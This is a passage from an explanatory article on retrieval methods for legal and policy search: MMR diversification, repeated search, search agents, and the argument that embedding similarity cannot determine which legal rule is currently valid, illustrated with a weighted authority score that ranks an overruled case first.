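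The calculation takes about 20 microseconds per query. On HotpotQA, the rule achieved 60 percent of the improvement that choosing the best method for each question would have brought. But Brouillette and colleagues took the number of required pieces from the benchmark's answer key, and an oversight reviewer may not know how many clauses a decision needs. They tested general questions and a few scientific and financial collections, and no experts judged the gains.

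Diversification could help oversight tools because policies and contracts contain many near-copies, but nearly identical clauses can have opposite effects. If last year's rule ranks first, maximal marginal relevance (MMR) lowers the score of this year's rule for resembling it, even if the only difference is the word "not". A tool should therefore remove outdated versions before it diversifies the results.

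#### Searching again

A system can also search repeatedly and use what it finds to improve the next query. Zhao and colleagues tested a simple version in which Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted an answer from the first results, the system added the draft to the query, and the process ran for three rounds. The best system built on Gemini Embedding 2 used this method and had a recall of 46 percent in its top ten results. Averaged over all the embedding models, though, a single embedding search did only slightly worse.

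The extra rounds also narrowed the gap between questions in lay language and questions in legal language, probably because the drafts used legal terms. Legal experts labeled results from the best systems for 30 questions. But each of those systems used repeated search, a reranker, or both, so the experts' labels can't show how much either improved on a plain search.

An agent decides for itself what to search for and when to stop. In the 2026 comparisons on the simulated bank's tasks and on hard research questions, agents did about as well with file commands or BM25 as with embeddings. Searching further seems to make up for a weaker search method, at least on these tasks. The tests scored only completed tasks and final answers, so they don't show whether an expert would have accepted the passages the agents retrieved.

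In the address search, an agent that read the processor clause could look up the definition of "processor" next. It would find the exception only if it also searched for exceptions or read the rest of the policy. Reading everything means the result doesn't depend on the next query, but it requires processing more text, as in the police policy test.

### Whether better similarity can be enough in law

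If a rule's validity depends on hierarchy, time and official acts, as De Martim argues, better embeddings can't close the gap in law. Some relations between provisions are also one-way, but cosine similarity gives the same score in both directions. For example, an item in a list depends on the opening words of its article, which don't depend on any particular item. Some search models score a query and a passage asymmetrically, but those scores don't indicate which provision governs which.

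Ranking also can't guarantee completeness. If a reviewer asks for all the exceptions to an article, a top-k search returns the k most similar passages whether the article has two exceptions or twenty. A system that stores the document's structure can list every item under the article.

His clearest example is the presumption of innocence in Brazil's constitution, whose wording hasn't changed since 1988. A 1991 ruling allowed imprisonment once a first appeal had upheld the conviction. A 2009 ruling required a final judgment, a 2016 ruling removed that requirement, and rulings in 2019 restored it. These rulings all concern the same question, so they can all be highly similar to it. Finding the current law requires a record of which ruling replaced which.

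De Martim therefore proposes that legal tools use fixed procedures to determine from such a record which version applied on a given date. If no version was in force, the system should report that instead of returning the closest text. A language model could still interpret the question and write the answer, but it wouldn't decide which rule was valid. He judges that existing remedies each solve part of the problem. For example, he rates structure-aware splitting as partial to strong at preserving a document's structure but weak at handling time and tracing official acts.

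The reply is that developers can add the missing information around an ordinary search. Ho, Colby and Fisher (2025), in *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a prototype for fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. It covers 209 cases and stores the paragraphs on each of the doctrine's four factors separately. A language model first analyzes the user's dispute by those factors, and the analysis guides the search. The system then ranks the cases by:

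score = w₁ × text similarity + w₂ × citation authority + w₃ × court authority

All three parts range from 0 to 1, and the user sets weights that add up to 1. Citation authority comes from PageRank, which gives more credit for citations from widely cited cases. Court authority uses the same method on the links between courts and the courts that hear their appeals.

In preliminary tests, the prototype returned more authoritative cases than a search by similarity alone. This is weak evidence that the results were more relevant, because the formula directly rewards authority. Ho and colleagues hadn't yet tested which weights work best. They also point out that PageRank undervalues recent decisions, which have had little time to collect citations. Their example is the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, which most legal scholars consider highly significant.

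A weighted score can make this problem worse when a new ruling replaces an old one. Suppose the score gives a weight of 0.6 to text similarity, 0.2 to citation authority and 0.2 to court level, and both rulings come from the highest court, which scores 1. The old ruling has a similarity of 0.95 and a citation authority of 0.8, so it scores 0.93. The new ruling has a similarity of 0.90 and a citation authority of 0.1, so it scores 0.76. The overruled case ranks first because its similarity and past citations make up for its lack of validity.

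Both approaches add information that the embeddings lack. A score suits a choice between valid precedents, where authority is a matter of degree. De Martim's case for a fixed check is stronger when the question is whether a rule is in force, since the answer is usually yes or no. His proposal does need people to maintain the record, and some changes are hard to record. For example, a new law can repeal an older one without naming it, and lawyers may disagree about whether it has. De Martim says that in such cases the system should rely on an official decision that recognizes the repeal or refer the question to a person.
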